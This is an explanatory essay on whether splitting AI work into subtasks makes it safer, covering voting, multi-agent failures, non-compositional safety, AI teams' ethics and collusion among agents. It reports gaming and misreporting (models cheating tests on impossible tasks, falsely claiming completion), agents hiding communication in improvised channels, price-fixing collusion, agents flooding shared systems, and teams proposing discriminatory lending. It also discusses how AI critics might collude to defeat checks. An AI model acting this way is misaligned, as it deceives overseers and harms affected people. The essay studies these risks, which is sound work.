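How much voting can achieve on harder work depends on how much of a model's error is the same every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this for several models, in research done through a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. They asked each question many times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

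Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if all of its error comes from variance.

For example, suppose two models each fail 20% of 100 software tests, and each is scored on the share of its error that comes from variance. The consistent model fails the same 20 tests on every run, so all of its error is bias and it scores 0. The erratic model has a 20% chance of failing each test. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, its average result on each test is 0.8, so bias² is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and it scores 0.16/0.20 = 0.8. Voting until one answer leads by three would raise the erratic model's success rate from 80% to 98%, but would not help the consistent one.

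Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about how an AI would behave in safety-relevant situations. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from scatter. This was also true between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, even though they were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were less erratic than smaller ones on easy questions, but about as erratic, or more so, on the hardest questions.

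The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, repetition should remove many of them. When they averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, variance (the random part of the error) fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but bias (the systematic part) did not change. If variance makes up 80% of a model's error, averaging 32 answers cuts the total to 22.5% of what it was, and almost nine tenths of the remaining error is bias. So a system that relies on averaging or voting has fewer failures, but further repetition can't fix most of those that remain.

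In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM pointed out that the paper's measure of incoherence is a ratio, so it doesn't show how large or harmful the errors are. Under this measure, a nearly perfect model would count as highly incoherent if its tiny errors were random, and a broken program would count as highly coherent if it always gave the same answer. RobertM also argued that in most of the experiments, larger models were either as erratic as smaller ones or less so. The researchers replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for their measure and revised their blog post, but they defended the finding about length as extremely robust.

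*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that this finding might come from the questions rather than the models, because a long chain of plausible reasoning can probably justify more of the possible answers than a short one can. The cause makes little difference when deciding whether to use voting, since scattered errors cancel out either way. It does matter for whether splitting a long task into short ones will make the model less erratic, and the experiments don't settle that.

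Two other limits seem more important for decomposition. Hägele and colleagues note that actions in the world often can't be undone. A city can calculate the load on a foundation 32 times and compare the answers, but it can pour the foundation only once, so any voting has to happen before the action. Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks with clear right answers and believed the training goals were well matched to those tasks. Flawed scoring in training would push every run in the same direction. If training had taught a model to side with its grader, as happened with o3, all the voters would tend to share that fault. Using different models might help, but the researchers cite evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

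### Wrong instructions and lost information

Voting also doesn't protect against a bad instruction, because every voter receives the same one. If the coordinator asks for foundations to suit 13 metres of soft ground when the soft ground is actually deeper, three runs can agree on a design that will sink.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied how often teams of AI agents go wrong in ways like this. They examined more than 200 records of agents at work in seven systems and sorted the failures into 14 types. The types fall into three groups:

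| Group | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The specification of the task and the agents' roles, including agents that ignored it | 41.8% |
| Coordination between agents | 36.9% |
| Checking the work | 21.3% |

In one case, an agent working with a phone app knew what kind of username the login required but never told the agent directing it, and the login kept failing. In other systems, a checker reviewed the work only superficially. Both kinds of failure can occur even when each agent is capable of its own subtask. Cemri and colleagues tried redesigning parts of the systems, and two of their fixes raised success by 9.4% and 15.6%, which helped but fell far short of solving the problem.

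*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) cites a later version of the study, with over 1,600 records. That version concluded that better models alone would not remove all of these failures, because a badly organised group can fail even when its members are capable. The paper takes this as a reason to split work into steps and use voting. This is an odd remedy for the failures in the table, because voting can correct a run that misunderstood its instructions but can't supply a username that was never passed on.

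The systems in the original study used models that are now old, but more recent work still finds similar problems, though the evidence is patchy. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same classification to agents carrying out diagnostic investigations. Coordination failures made up 32.3% of the total, and failures of checking were a strong sign that the whole task would fail. Gemini 3 Flash, a newer Google model, had fewer failures than the other models compared, so better models help. *DCFA* (September 2026) still lists cascading errors among the weaknesses of agent teams, especially on long jobs.

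Many of these mistakes are hard to notice. According to *MAESTRO* (2026), teams of agents often finish a faulty job without producing any error message, and AI judges that look at the same output can disagree about what went wrong. The coordinator, seeing no error, then passes the result on. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that feedback between agents can also amplify one agent's failures. For example, the run that misread the soil survey might later see the finished foundation design and take its depth of 13 metres as confirmation of the misreading.

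A coordinator can also make a subtask impossible by dividing the job badly, and models don't always report that they can't do it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites two developers' own figures for impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished the task in 29% of attempts. A failed subtask is fairly harmless if the model reports the failure, since the coordinator can divide the work differently. If the model falsely reports success, later subtasks go ahead without the work they depend on.

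### Ten papers with one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute, consider a job whose final answer is hard to check. Some developers plan to have AI agents research whether the next, more capable AI system is safe. The agents would run experiments and write papers, and someone would combine the results to estimate the chance that the new system is scheming, or pursuing a hidden aim. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the research agents is scheming.

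An individual paper might contain a mistake that reviewers miss. Training makes this more likely, because agents trained on human approval tend to keep the errors that people don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would make, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming. Agents can also produce papers faster than people can read them carefully.

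The combined estimate can also be wrong when each paper is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all give evidence that the new system isn't scheming and all rely on the same theory of how such systems behave. Suppose researchers initially put the chance of scheming at 50%, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%. But if there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong, there is a 20% chance that the papers provide no evidence and the chance of scheming is still 50%. The correct estimate is then 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 0.1%, or about 10%. Treating the papers as independent makes the danger look a hundred times smaller than it is. An eleventh paper based on the same theory would hardly change the correct estimate.

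Research agents can share errors because they have the same training data or are copies of the same model, and their human reviewers can share biases too. Some of these connections are easy to find, such as when two papers use the same technique. Others are much harder to find, because a group of papers can depend on each other in ways that comparing them in pairs doesn't reveal. Asking an agent to pick out the few most important papers makes the findings easier to combine, but the result then depends on that agent's judgement.

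Splitting the assessment into subtasks doesn't solve this. Debate, for instance, usually assumes that the subclaims together prove the main claim. In a safety assessment, each part gives only a probability, and whoever combines the probabilities has to know how the parts are related. Bowkis and colleagues say no existing method of this kind handles that satisfactorily. Some subtasks also require judgements on which experts disagree, such as how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting is still useful if people can judge the pieces more reliably than the whole, but consider it an open question how often that is true.

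The paper makes an argument and doesn't measure how often shared errors would go unnoticed in practice. But its point about combining evidence follows from simple probability and applies to any job that ends in a judgement based on many partial results. Five checks of the bridge design that all use the mistaken depth of 13 metres provide little more evidence than one. The bridge's engineers can at least drive loaded lorries across it to test it before it opens. Researchers have no equally safe way to test an AI system that might be dangerous once it is in use, so they could discover a mistake shared by all their evidence only after deploying it.

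## How acceptable parts can combine into an unacceptable result

A job can also go wrong when no subtask contains a mistake. Suppose one run designs the lightest bridge deck the specification allows, and another designs solid railings to shelter pedestrians from the wind. A reviewer could reasonably approve both, but the bridge might sway dangerously because the solid railings catch the wind and the light deck does little to resist it.

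A property is compositional if the whole must have it whenever every part does. Being made of steel is compositional, but weighing less than a tonne is not, because the weights of the parts add up. Some security properties are compositional. For example, if no part of a system can reach the internet, the system can't either. If safety were compositional, people could approve a large system by approving each of its parts.

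Splitting a powerful AI's work into narrow subtasks doesn't remove the main misalignment risks. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a very simple counterexample. One agent has capability A, another has capability B, and a forbidden result requires both, so the agents can reach it only together. For instance, one agent can read patients' records but can't send anything outside the hospital, while another can send emails but can't read records. Tested separately, neither agent can leak a record, but together they can if the first is able to pass text to the second.

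Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The paper also finds that 42.6% of 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks of AI tool use contained something that required several capabilities at once. The pattern is therefore common in ordinary work, though the figure doesn't measure how often the combination is dangerous. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) cites warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic about a combination that is often dangerous, in which an agent handles untrusted outside content and also has powerful tools. For example, hidden instructions in a web page do much more harm if the agent that reads the page can also move money.

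Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group can also lack good properties that all its members have, such as accepting human correction. People can exploit this gap by assembling a harmful result from requests that each look harmless.

### A lander that followed its specification

Engineers faced this problem long before teams of AI agents existed. In *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, Nancy Leveson distinguishes accidents caused by a failed component from those caused by working components interacting badly. One of her examples of the second kind is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999.

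Each of the lander's legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown. The software had to cut the engines within 50 milliseconds of landing, or the craft might tip over. But the sensors typically gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, about 1,500 metres above the surface. The software accepted any signal that lasted for two readings, and the false signal was likely to last that long on at least one leg. At 40 metres, the software started using the sensor data, treated the earlier false signal as a landing and shut off the engines. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, investigators judged this the probable cause of the loss, and the lander would have hit the surface at 22 metres per second.

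The lander's sensors behaved in a way that engineers already knew about, and its engines stopped on command. Leveson says that in accidents like this one, the software also operates exactly as specified. The lander as a whole had a requirement to ignore the false signals, but the requirement didn't describe them, and the developers didn't understand the effect well enough to allow for it, so the requirement never reached the software.

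Tests of the separate parts missed the problem because they left out the false signals. A test of the parts together might have caught it, but according to lecture notes from the University of Toronto, someone had wired the sensors wrongly, so they detected no touchdown. The engineers corrected the wiring but didn't repeat the full test.

Leveson concludes that safety is a property of a whole system. An engineer can find out how reliable a valve is by testing it alone, but can't say whether it is safe without knowing what plant it will go into, because the same valve may be fine in one plant and dangerous in another. This complicates Drexler's picture, in which people reuse designs and services from a library, since approval for one job doesn't carry over to the next.

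Some safety rules apply only to a combination of parts. Leveson's example is that the power must never be on while the access door to high-voltage equipment is open. Nobody can test for this by examining the door or the power supply alone.

### Hoping that good parts make a good whole

Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025), in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, propose a training method that depends on acceptable parts usually making an acceptable whole. They want to use an AI that is more capable than people while keeping human judgement in the process. The AI acts as a planner and splits a hard task into subtasks that a human-level AI, trained to follow human values, can solve and judge. The planner then combines the solutions, and an automatic verifier checks whether the final answer is correct. Its reward is

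correctness of the final answer + sum of the approval scores for the subtasks

This reward doesn't measure whether the combination is acceptable to people. Mai and colleagues assume that the planner will learn to make acceptable combinations anyway, because it will have learned the judge's standards for the parts. They call this the "part-to-complete generalization" hypothesis.

They illustrate the difficulty with a group dinner. The subtasks are asking a guest which restaurants they like, finding one that suits everybody, and booking a table. A sensible planner does these in order. A bad one books every restaurant that any guest mentions and looks for the overlap afterwards. With six guests who have five favourites each, that could mean 30 bookings. The code that books a table is the same in both cases, so a judge who sees only that code has no reason to object.

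Mai and colleagues expect the hypothesis to hold to some extent and say that researchers need to measure how far. They also suggest ways to make it hold more often. One is to restrict how the planner combines parts. For example, forbidding loops inside loops would have ruled out the bad dinner program as written, but the planner could still make the same mistake by collecting all the names in one loop and booking them all in a second.

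A better suggestion is to make subtasks about as complex as a person can judge, because simpler subtasks leave more of the thinking to the step that combines them. This counts against dividing work as finely as possible, as in the Towers of Hanoi experiment. Mai and colleagues also suggest having the judge read a summary of the complete solution. That seems sensible too, but it means reviewing the whole again, so it supports the hypothesis more than it relies on it.

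### Three reviewers and two questions

Splitting up a review can cause trouble even if all the reviewers are competent and consistent. Suppose a city asks three people to review a plan for demolishing its old bridge, and will go ahead only if the plan is both legal and safe:

| | Legal? | Safe? | Go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer B | No | Yes | No |
| Reviewer C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
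| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The plan passes if the city counts votes on each question separately, but two of the three reviewers reject it if the city asks each for an overall verdict. Each question has a majority in favour, but only C belongs to both majorities.

Legal scholars first discussed this problem in courts with several judges. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, the philosophers List and Pettit (2002) showed that it can affect any group that judges connected questions, and called it a discursive dilemma. In one of their examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to fund a guard against electrocution. They should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these claims, so each claim passes two to one, even though all three workers oppose the sacrifice.

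A cleverer voting rule won't fully solve this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes an impossibility theorem that came after List and Pettit's original and is stronger. Suppose a rule must accept any consistent set of opinions from each member, always give a complete and consistent group answer, settle each question only by the votes on that question, and respect unanimous votes. For questions connected like those above, the only such rule is to copy the same member's opinions every time. To avoid that, a group has to give up one of these conditions. It can, for instance, vote on legality and safety and then deduce the verdict, ignoring what members think of the plan overall.

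It isn't obvious that this is worse than voting on the whole plan. Suppose each reviewer is right about each question 90% of the time, independently. A majority of three is then right about a given question 97.2% of the time. The chance that the city approves a plan is:

| The plan is really | Votes on each question | Votes on the whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and safe | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Legal but unsafe | 2.7% | 2.3% |

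If the city votes question by question, it approves more good plans and only slightly more bad ones. That would be a good trade for most decisions, but the more cautious voting method looks better where one wrong approval could be a disaster.

The dilemma shows that split reviews can approve a plan most of the reviewers would refuse, and the city might never find out. It doesn't show that split reviews generally reach wrong answers. If one panel considers only legality and another only safety, nobody is asked about the plan as a whole. Asking each reviewer for an overall verdict as well would take little extra work, and if most of those verdicts conflicted with the result of the split review, that would be a good reason to look more closely.

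The calculation also assumes that only legality and safety matter. A split review can do worse if something else matters and no reviewer is assigned to check it.

### Twelve jobs for teams and single agents

In *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), Shen, Zhu and colleagues from Anthropic and several other institutions tested whether teams of AI agents behave as well as one agent working alone. They used 12 jobs in which the profitable choice tended to be the unethical one.

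Ten of the jobs were for an imaginary consulting firm. The researchers based each client's request on a major case brought by a US federal agency, such as one over discriminatory lending or cheating on emissions tests. The team had managers, specialists in areas such as cost analysis, and interns who handled tasks such as searching the web. The team members exchanged emails, and a communications director wrote the final proposal. For comparison, a single agent received the same request with a list of roles, and had to simulate a discussion between them before writing its proposal.

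The other two jobs were for a software team. A project manager split the work into subtasks and assigned them to coding agents, which shared the code and asked one another for approval. One job was to build a system that recommends 50 news articles, using data in which false articles tended to get more views. The other was to build a system that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging them. Here the single agent did all the coding itself, with extra rounds for the larger job.

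Every job had two scores:

| Job | Business score | Ethics score |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting proposals | AI graders' rating, using criteria from consulting competitions | AI graders' rating, using Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models |
| News recommendations | Total views | Share of false articles in the 50 |
| Sepsis treatment | Average cost per patient | Share of sepsis cases missed |

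The researchers ran each consulting job 15 times and each software job 50 times. When the agents were all copies of Claude Opus 4.1, the teams scored higher on business and lower on ethics than the single agents.

The difference was especially large for a bank that wanted more profit from consumer loans. The bank mentioned in its request that its most profitable customers were often poorer households and members of certain minority communities, who extended their loans and paid late fees. In the examples Shen and colleagues print, the single agent refused to target these people and suggested financial education and fairer products instead, scoring 2 out of 7 for business and 7 for ethics. The team of agents proposed finding postcodes where households earned less than $45,000 and selling loans there with 18-month refinancing cycles, scoring 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

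Across the consulting jobs, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on the 1-to-7 ethics scale, partly because they refused more often and a refusal gets close to full marks. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Single agents that wrote the requested proposal averaged 5.75, so the teams' proposals must have averaged about 3.5.

AI graders can have odd preferences, so the researchers also paid people to rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams. The raters judged what would happen if a company carried out each proposal, not how carefully it was worded. With scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1, people gave single agents 0.72 and teams 0.38, while the AI graders gave the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42. Leaving out refusals barely changed the human result. Only one person rated each proposal, and none of the raters were ethics experts, but this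 is fairly good evidence that the AI graders' preferences didn't create the gap.

### What went wrong inside the teams

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and found two likely causes. Constraints were lost when the manager divided the work, and consulting agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, did their part without considering its purpose. Consulting agents with broad roles did raise ethical concerns, and a single agent given the whole request considered the ethics explicitly.

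The software jobs showed a similar pattern. On the news job, the single agent combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as filtering out headlines in capitals, in 30 of 50 runs. The team relied on a language model alone in 37 of 50 runs.

In one of those runs, one agent wrote in the documentation that the system would minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that put the articles most likely to be false at the top. Neither could see the other's work. False articles made up 88% of the team's recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent and a target of under 5%. I would be wary of drawing much about ethics from this case.

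The agents may simply have misunderstood each other, since putting the most suspicious articles first would be correct in a list for moderators to check. Shen and colleagues accept that a failure of competence can show up as a failure of alignment.

The other cause was that teams ignored objections. Some consulting agents emailed ethical concerns, but agents busy with their own subtasks didn't respond and then left the objectors out of later emails. In one news run, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the strategy anyway. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and sign off.

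Even when an objection had an effect, the effect wasn't always good. In the bank's case, the agents' ethical concerns led the team to add a plan for documents defending the scheme to regulators.

### How much of this comes from splitting the work

The size of the gap depends heavily on the model. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. This is how far teams fell below single agents on ethics, with all scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

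| Jobs | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

With Opus 4.5, the gap nearly closed in two of the three settings. In the third, the news job, the model behaved better alone and in teams by the same amount, so the gap remained. The teams' business advantage in consulting also shrank, from 0.550 to 0.062, which suggests that much of it had come from proposals the newer model wouldn't make. A few teams still produced very unethical proposals in the jobs about an election and a car plant.

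A better model removed most of the problem without any change to how the teams were organised, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to split work. But a developer couldn't have predicted from the single agents' scores alone that the news gap would remain.

The researchers found no consistent gap with OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team. Teams of GPT-5-Mini often failed to send their emails in the right format, and did worse on business than single agents. Anthropic's principles may be an unfair test for another company's models, so the researchers also graded them against OpenAI's published specification, and found differences in only some of the jobs. The large gaps therefore come from a few Claude models that are now old.

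The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the work, since a team differs from a single agent in having several separate runs, different role instructions, and requests from other agents. Shen and colleagues observe that agents trained to be helpful tend to go along with one another, adding a caveat to an unethical idea that a single agent would have rejected. This deference could occur even if every agent knew the whole job.

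Another of their tests makes it harder to blame narrow roles alone. They sampled 90 consulting teams with 3 to 16 agents, varying the hierarchy, the email connections and the mix of specialists and generalists. These differences had little effect, but the share of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered much more. If narrow roles were the main cause, teams with more specialists should have done clearly worse. But all of these teams divided the work somehow, so the test can't show what would happen without division. A cleaner experiment would give the same agents the same subtasks, with and without a reminder of the ethical limits on the whole job.

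Großmann (2026) cites the study in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* to argue that alignment has to be established again at each level, from single systems to groups to societies. But Großmann also cautions that none of the cited studies shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to start with. In this study, the researchers also chose jobs for their conflict between profit and ethics, so the results are weak evidence of how often a team would go wrong on ordinary work.

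The researchers' shorter account, more cautiously titled *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, concludes that safety results for single agents don't establish that teams of agents are safe. The evidence supports that conclusion well, but not the stronger claim that splitting work generally makes AI less ethical.

### Giving every subtask the constraints

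If constraints drop out when a coordinator divides a job, the obvious remedy is to write them into every subtask. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation between agents, includes instructions that require coordinators to give each sub-agent the reason for its work, enough background, explicit constraints and acceptance criteria.

Other advice leaves more room for omissions. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, recommends stating the exact question, the permitted sources and tools, the answer format, the criteria for success, and when to stop and report uncertainty. A coordinator could specify all of that for "find the postcodes with the highest revenue per loan" and never mention discrimination. Including the reason for the work, as *MS-Eval* does, gives the agent a chance to notice the problem. The lander example supports this, because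 its software designers were required to ignore false signals but didn't understand why.

A coordinator could instead give every agent the entire context. In Claude Code, an ordinary sub-agent starts without the earlier conversation, while a "fork" inherits all of it. A fork is less likely to miss a constraint, but using one removes the limits on information that were a large part of the safety case for splitting. It is usually better to pass on only the constraint. For example, an instruction not to select customers by income or neighbourhood reveals very little about the client.

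This works only for constraints that someone has thought of. In the software jobs, according to Shen and colleagues, agents usually discovered the conflict between business and ethics while doing the work, so a list written at the start could easily have missed it. Having email wasn't enough for the consulting teams, so agents also need a way to report conflicts as they find them and a coordinator that has to respond before the work continues.

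Some constraints can be turned into compositional ones. If a bridge deck may weigh at most 900 tonnes, the coordinator can give each of three design teams a limit of 300 tonnes. If every team keeps to its limit, the deck will be light enough. However, these limits also rule out some good designs, such as one with parts weighing 320, 250 and 300 tonnes, which total only 870. Budgets like this suit weight, money and computing time, but it is hard to see what the equivalent would be for fairness in lending.

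A computer can check permissions more directly. Spera's method starts with a list of everything the agents can do between them, adds whatever those capabilities make possible, and repeats until it finds nothing new to add. If a forbidden result appears in the list, the combination is unsafe. For the hospital, the list would start with "read records" and "send emails", and the method would soon add "leak records". The check is fast even for large systems, but it finds only the dangers that somebody has described in its rules.

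### Reviewing the finished result

Reviewing the finished result can catch problems that nobody predicted. Counting the false articles among the 50 recommendations would have exposed the faulty news system immediately, regardless of its documentation. But the reviewers in that experiment mostly looked at separate pieces of code.

Whoever reviews the whole needs to see the original request and the result, and to have the authority to reject the result. The reviewer then has as broad a view as a coordinator, but can only refuse or raise an alarm. If the reviewer is an AI, Anderson recommends using a different model from the one under review, ideally from a different family, so that the two are less likely to go wrong in the same way.

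People often split work because the whole is too large or too hard to judge. The summaries that Mai and colleagues suggest would help, but a summary can describe the system the agents meant to build rather than the one they built, as the documentation for the news system did. Where possible, the reviewer should test what the result does. Shen and colleagues leave monitoring agents and team-wide constraints to future work, so their study doesn't show how much of the ethics gap either would close.

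A test of the whole system also has to be repeated whenever a part changes. A news recommender can run again on the same articles in minutes, but retesting a spacecraft or a bridge is expensive. After a small correction, such as rewiring a sensor, engineers can be tempted to test only the part that changed.

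## How unassigned aims can arise across subtasks

AI systems working on separate subtasks can together behave as if they had an aim that nobody gave to any of them. Sometimes no single system has the aim, and the behaviour comes from competition among the systems or from people keeping the ones that do well. In other cases, the systems find one another and start working together on something their developers didn't want. Drexler considered both possibilities in the 2019 report and thought people could manage them. The most striking evidence since then comes from July 2026, when about 700 AI agents, each with its own narrow task, joined an attack on another company's computers.

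### Tropisms

A plant grows towards the light without planning to, which biologists call a tropism. Drexler uses the word for the way a whole system of services can drift towards the convergent instrumental goals when no service is planning to pursue them:

| Goal | How a system of services drifts towards it |
|---|---|
| Staying in existence | People keep software that does useful work and doesn't break itself |
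| Keeping goals intact | Security services protect other programs from tampering |
| Becoming more intelligent | Many separate research jobs add up to more capable AI |
| Improving technology | Competition rewards better hardware and software |
| Acquiring resources | Services earn resources by being useful, or get them by theft or fraud |

The global economy already does all of this, mostly through bounded jobs, and nobody supposes that it has a will.

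Goals that arise through these drifts are less worrying than the same goals in a single agent. An agent determined to keep its goals would resist its owner's changes, whereas security software keeps intruders out but still lets its owner upgrade or delete it. But even a service that doesn't resist can become very hard to switch off. If thousands of other programs depend on it, their owners will object to shutting it down.

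Selection can also spread a habit that nobody chose. Suppose a company uses many planning services and each month sends more work to the ones that finish on time. Services that reserve more computing than they need are rarely late, and at first they do 1% of the work. If the ratio of their work to the others' grows by 10% a month, they do about half the work after four years and 99% after eight. Nearly all the company's planning then reserves too much computing, though no service aimed to expand and no manager decided to favour the habit.

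Local incentives can produce a similar result in hours. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents submitted jobs to a shared system with limited capacity. Each agent was only trying to get its own jobs through, and with no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that repeated their requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

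### When a group counts as an agent

We should not assume that the hoarding company or the flooded queue is one greedy agent. Drexler calls the case for treating any group of capable AI systems as a single agent "extraordinarily weak". There is no standard way to combine several agents' preferences, and agents that each choose rationally can all end up worse off.

For example, suppose two bridge simulators share a computer and each can either ask for the time it needs or flood the machine with requests:

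| | Simulations by A | Simulations by B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ask for what they need | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Only A floods the machine | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Both flood the machine | 20 | 20 | 40 |

A completes more simulations by flooding the machine, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both flood it, and they complete 40 between them. From outside, the pair looks like a single agent trying to complete as many simulations as possible, but such an agent, in charge of both simulators, would have completed 60.

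A person dealing with a group can also consult one member and then ask its competitor for a second opinion, which isn't possible with a single agent. Drexler thinks it is circular to argue that a loose system of services would turn itself into an agent to gain resources or survive, because only something that already acted like an agent would do that.

*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* by Ngo compares services to the lobes of a brain. This is a good reply to part of the argument that splitting up work removes misalignment risks, because a brain has parts and is still an agent. How the parts are connected matters more than whether the system has parts, and in particular whether the system finds another way to the same result when someone blocks the first.

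Drexler largely accepts this. He acknowledges that there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents", that evolution produced powerful agents from simpler cognitive systems, and that coupled services might develop unintended and risky agent-like behaviour. He calls for research on how to design stable, transparent systems and on what a system would look like if it had started to act like an agent.

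In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind named a related idea "patchwork AGI". On this hypothesis, human-level general ability might appear in a network of narrower agents with complementary skills before any single system has it. Tests of individual agents would then miss it.

The groups studied so far don't fit that description well, because each member is already a general model. They also don't reliably form a capable whole. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, and all the games were bad. Telling the agents which teams to form, or making one chief executive, made little difference. Older models produced conflicting changes and abandoned them, while most of the newer ones avoided conflict by rarely editing one another's files.

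Groups do better when the work divides easily. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 software projects. They built their own tools, came to specialise in different kinds of flaw, and found 266 flaws. Separate agents, each assigned a part of the code, found 21 using about a quarter as much computation. But about half of the flaws the group found were in areas the separate agents had been told not to focus on, and the two methods were about equally efficient within the core code. This is evidence that groups can organise themselves, but only weak evidence that they gain abilities their members lack.

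Drexler expected that unwanted interactions between services would be routine, so researchers would be familiar with them long before they became dangerous. He seems right that they are routine, but in at least one important case researchers did not notice them at the time. OpenAI discovered that its agents had been using improvised channels to communicate during training only when it went back over old training records.

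### What makes collusion easy or hard

Drexler's worry about collusion concerned the use of AI systems to check one another. If an AI that proposes a plan can count on its AI critics to keep quiet about a flaw, adding critics achieves nothing. Drexler lists conditions that make this more or less likely:

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| Only a few systems have to take part | Many systems have to take part |
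| It works even if some refuse | It fails unless everyone joins in |
| The systems have similar histories and objectives | They have different histories or opposing objectives |
| They make repeated decisions and see one another's actions | Each decides once, and most actions are hidden |
| They all know that these conditions hold | They lack shared knowledge of their situation |

Drexler argues that ordinary good design already favours the right-hand column. Developers get better answers when several different systems propose them and several others criticise them. They can use fixed copies that remember nothing from earlier problems, and give each copy only the information its task requires. He says that adding more untrusted systems to such an arrangement can make the whole safer.

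The arithmetic supports this as long as the systems are different. Suppose a plot fails if any system exposes it, and each system independently has a 10% chance of doing so. With 20 systems, the plot survives with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%, and with 50, about 0.5%. But if the systems are copies that always make the same choice, the plot's chance of surviving stays at 90% however many there are.

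Drexler also considers an extreme case in which isolated superintelligent systems deduce one another's existence and choose to collude without communicating. He replies that such systems would also deduce that some of the others were unlike them and had opposing roles, and would see that collusion was risky, but this argument is weaker the less the systems differ.

In practice, the members of a team are often runs of one model, as in the products that Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) describes. Anthropic says the subagents in its research system have their own tools, instructions and lines of search, which makes their investigations more independent. This gives them different information and roles, as Drexler wanted, but it can't give them different training.

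Copies of a model can make surprisingly similar choices. When 30 agents started work on Anthropic's fantasy game at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In a fiction workshop where the agents could write about anything, several in different runs gave their first story the same title. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they'll have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models. Similarity doesn't always help agents cooperate. In a repeated game that rewarded cooperation, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment.

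### Sellers that fix prices

Anthropic tested collusion more directly by having three to eight agents compete as sellers. All paid the same wholesale price and had instructions to maximise their own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

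Suppose 30 customers each buy one item per round from the cheapest seller, splitting evenly between sellers if prices are equal. The item costs each seller 10, and they all charge 20. One seller could cut its price to 19 and take every customer for a round, but the others would then drop to 10, and no seller would profit after that.

| Sellers | Each seller's profit per round at 20 | Profit from undercutting once | Rounds until keeping to 20 earns more |
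|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 270 | 3 |
| 8 | 37.5 | 270 | 8 |

In a game with only one round, a seller always does better by undercutting the others. Repetition makes it worthwhile to keep the price high, and having fewer sellers makes this profitable sooner. When prices are public, everyone can see at once who has undercut the others. Removing the private channel therefore left the most important conditions in place. The prices themselves were enough, so the sellers didn't need to invent a way of signalling, which the auction agents in the MONA research had failed to do.

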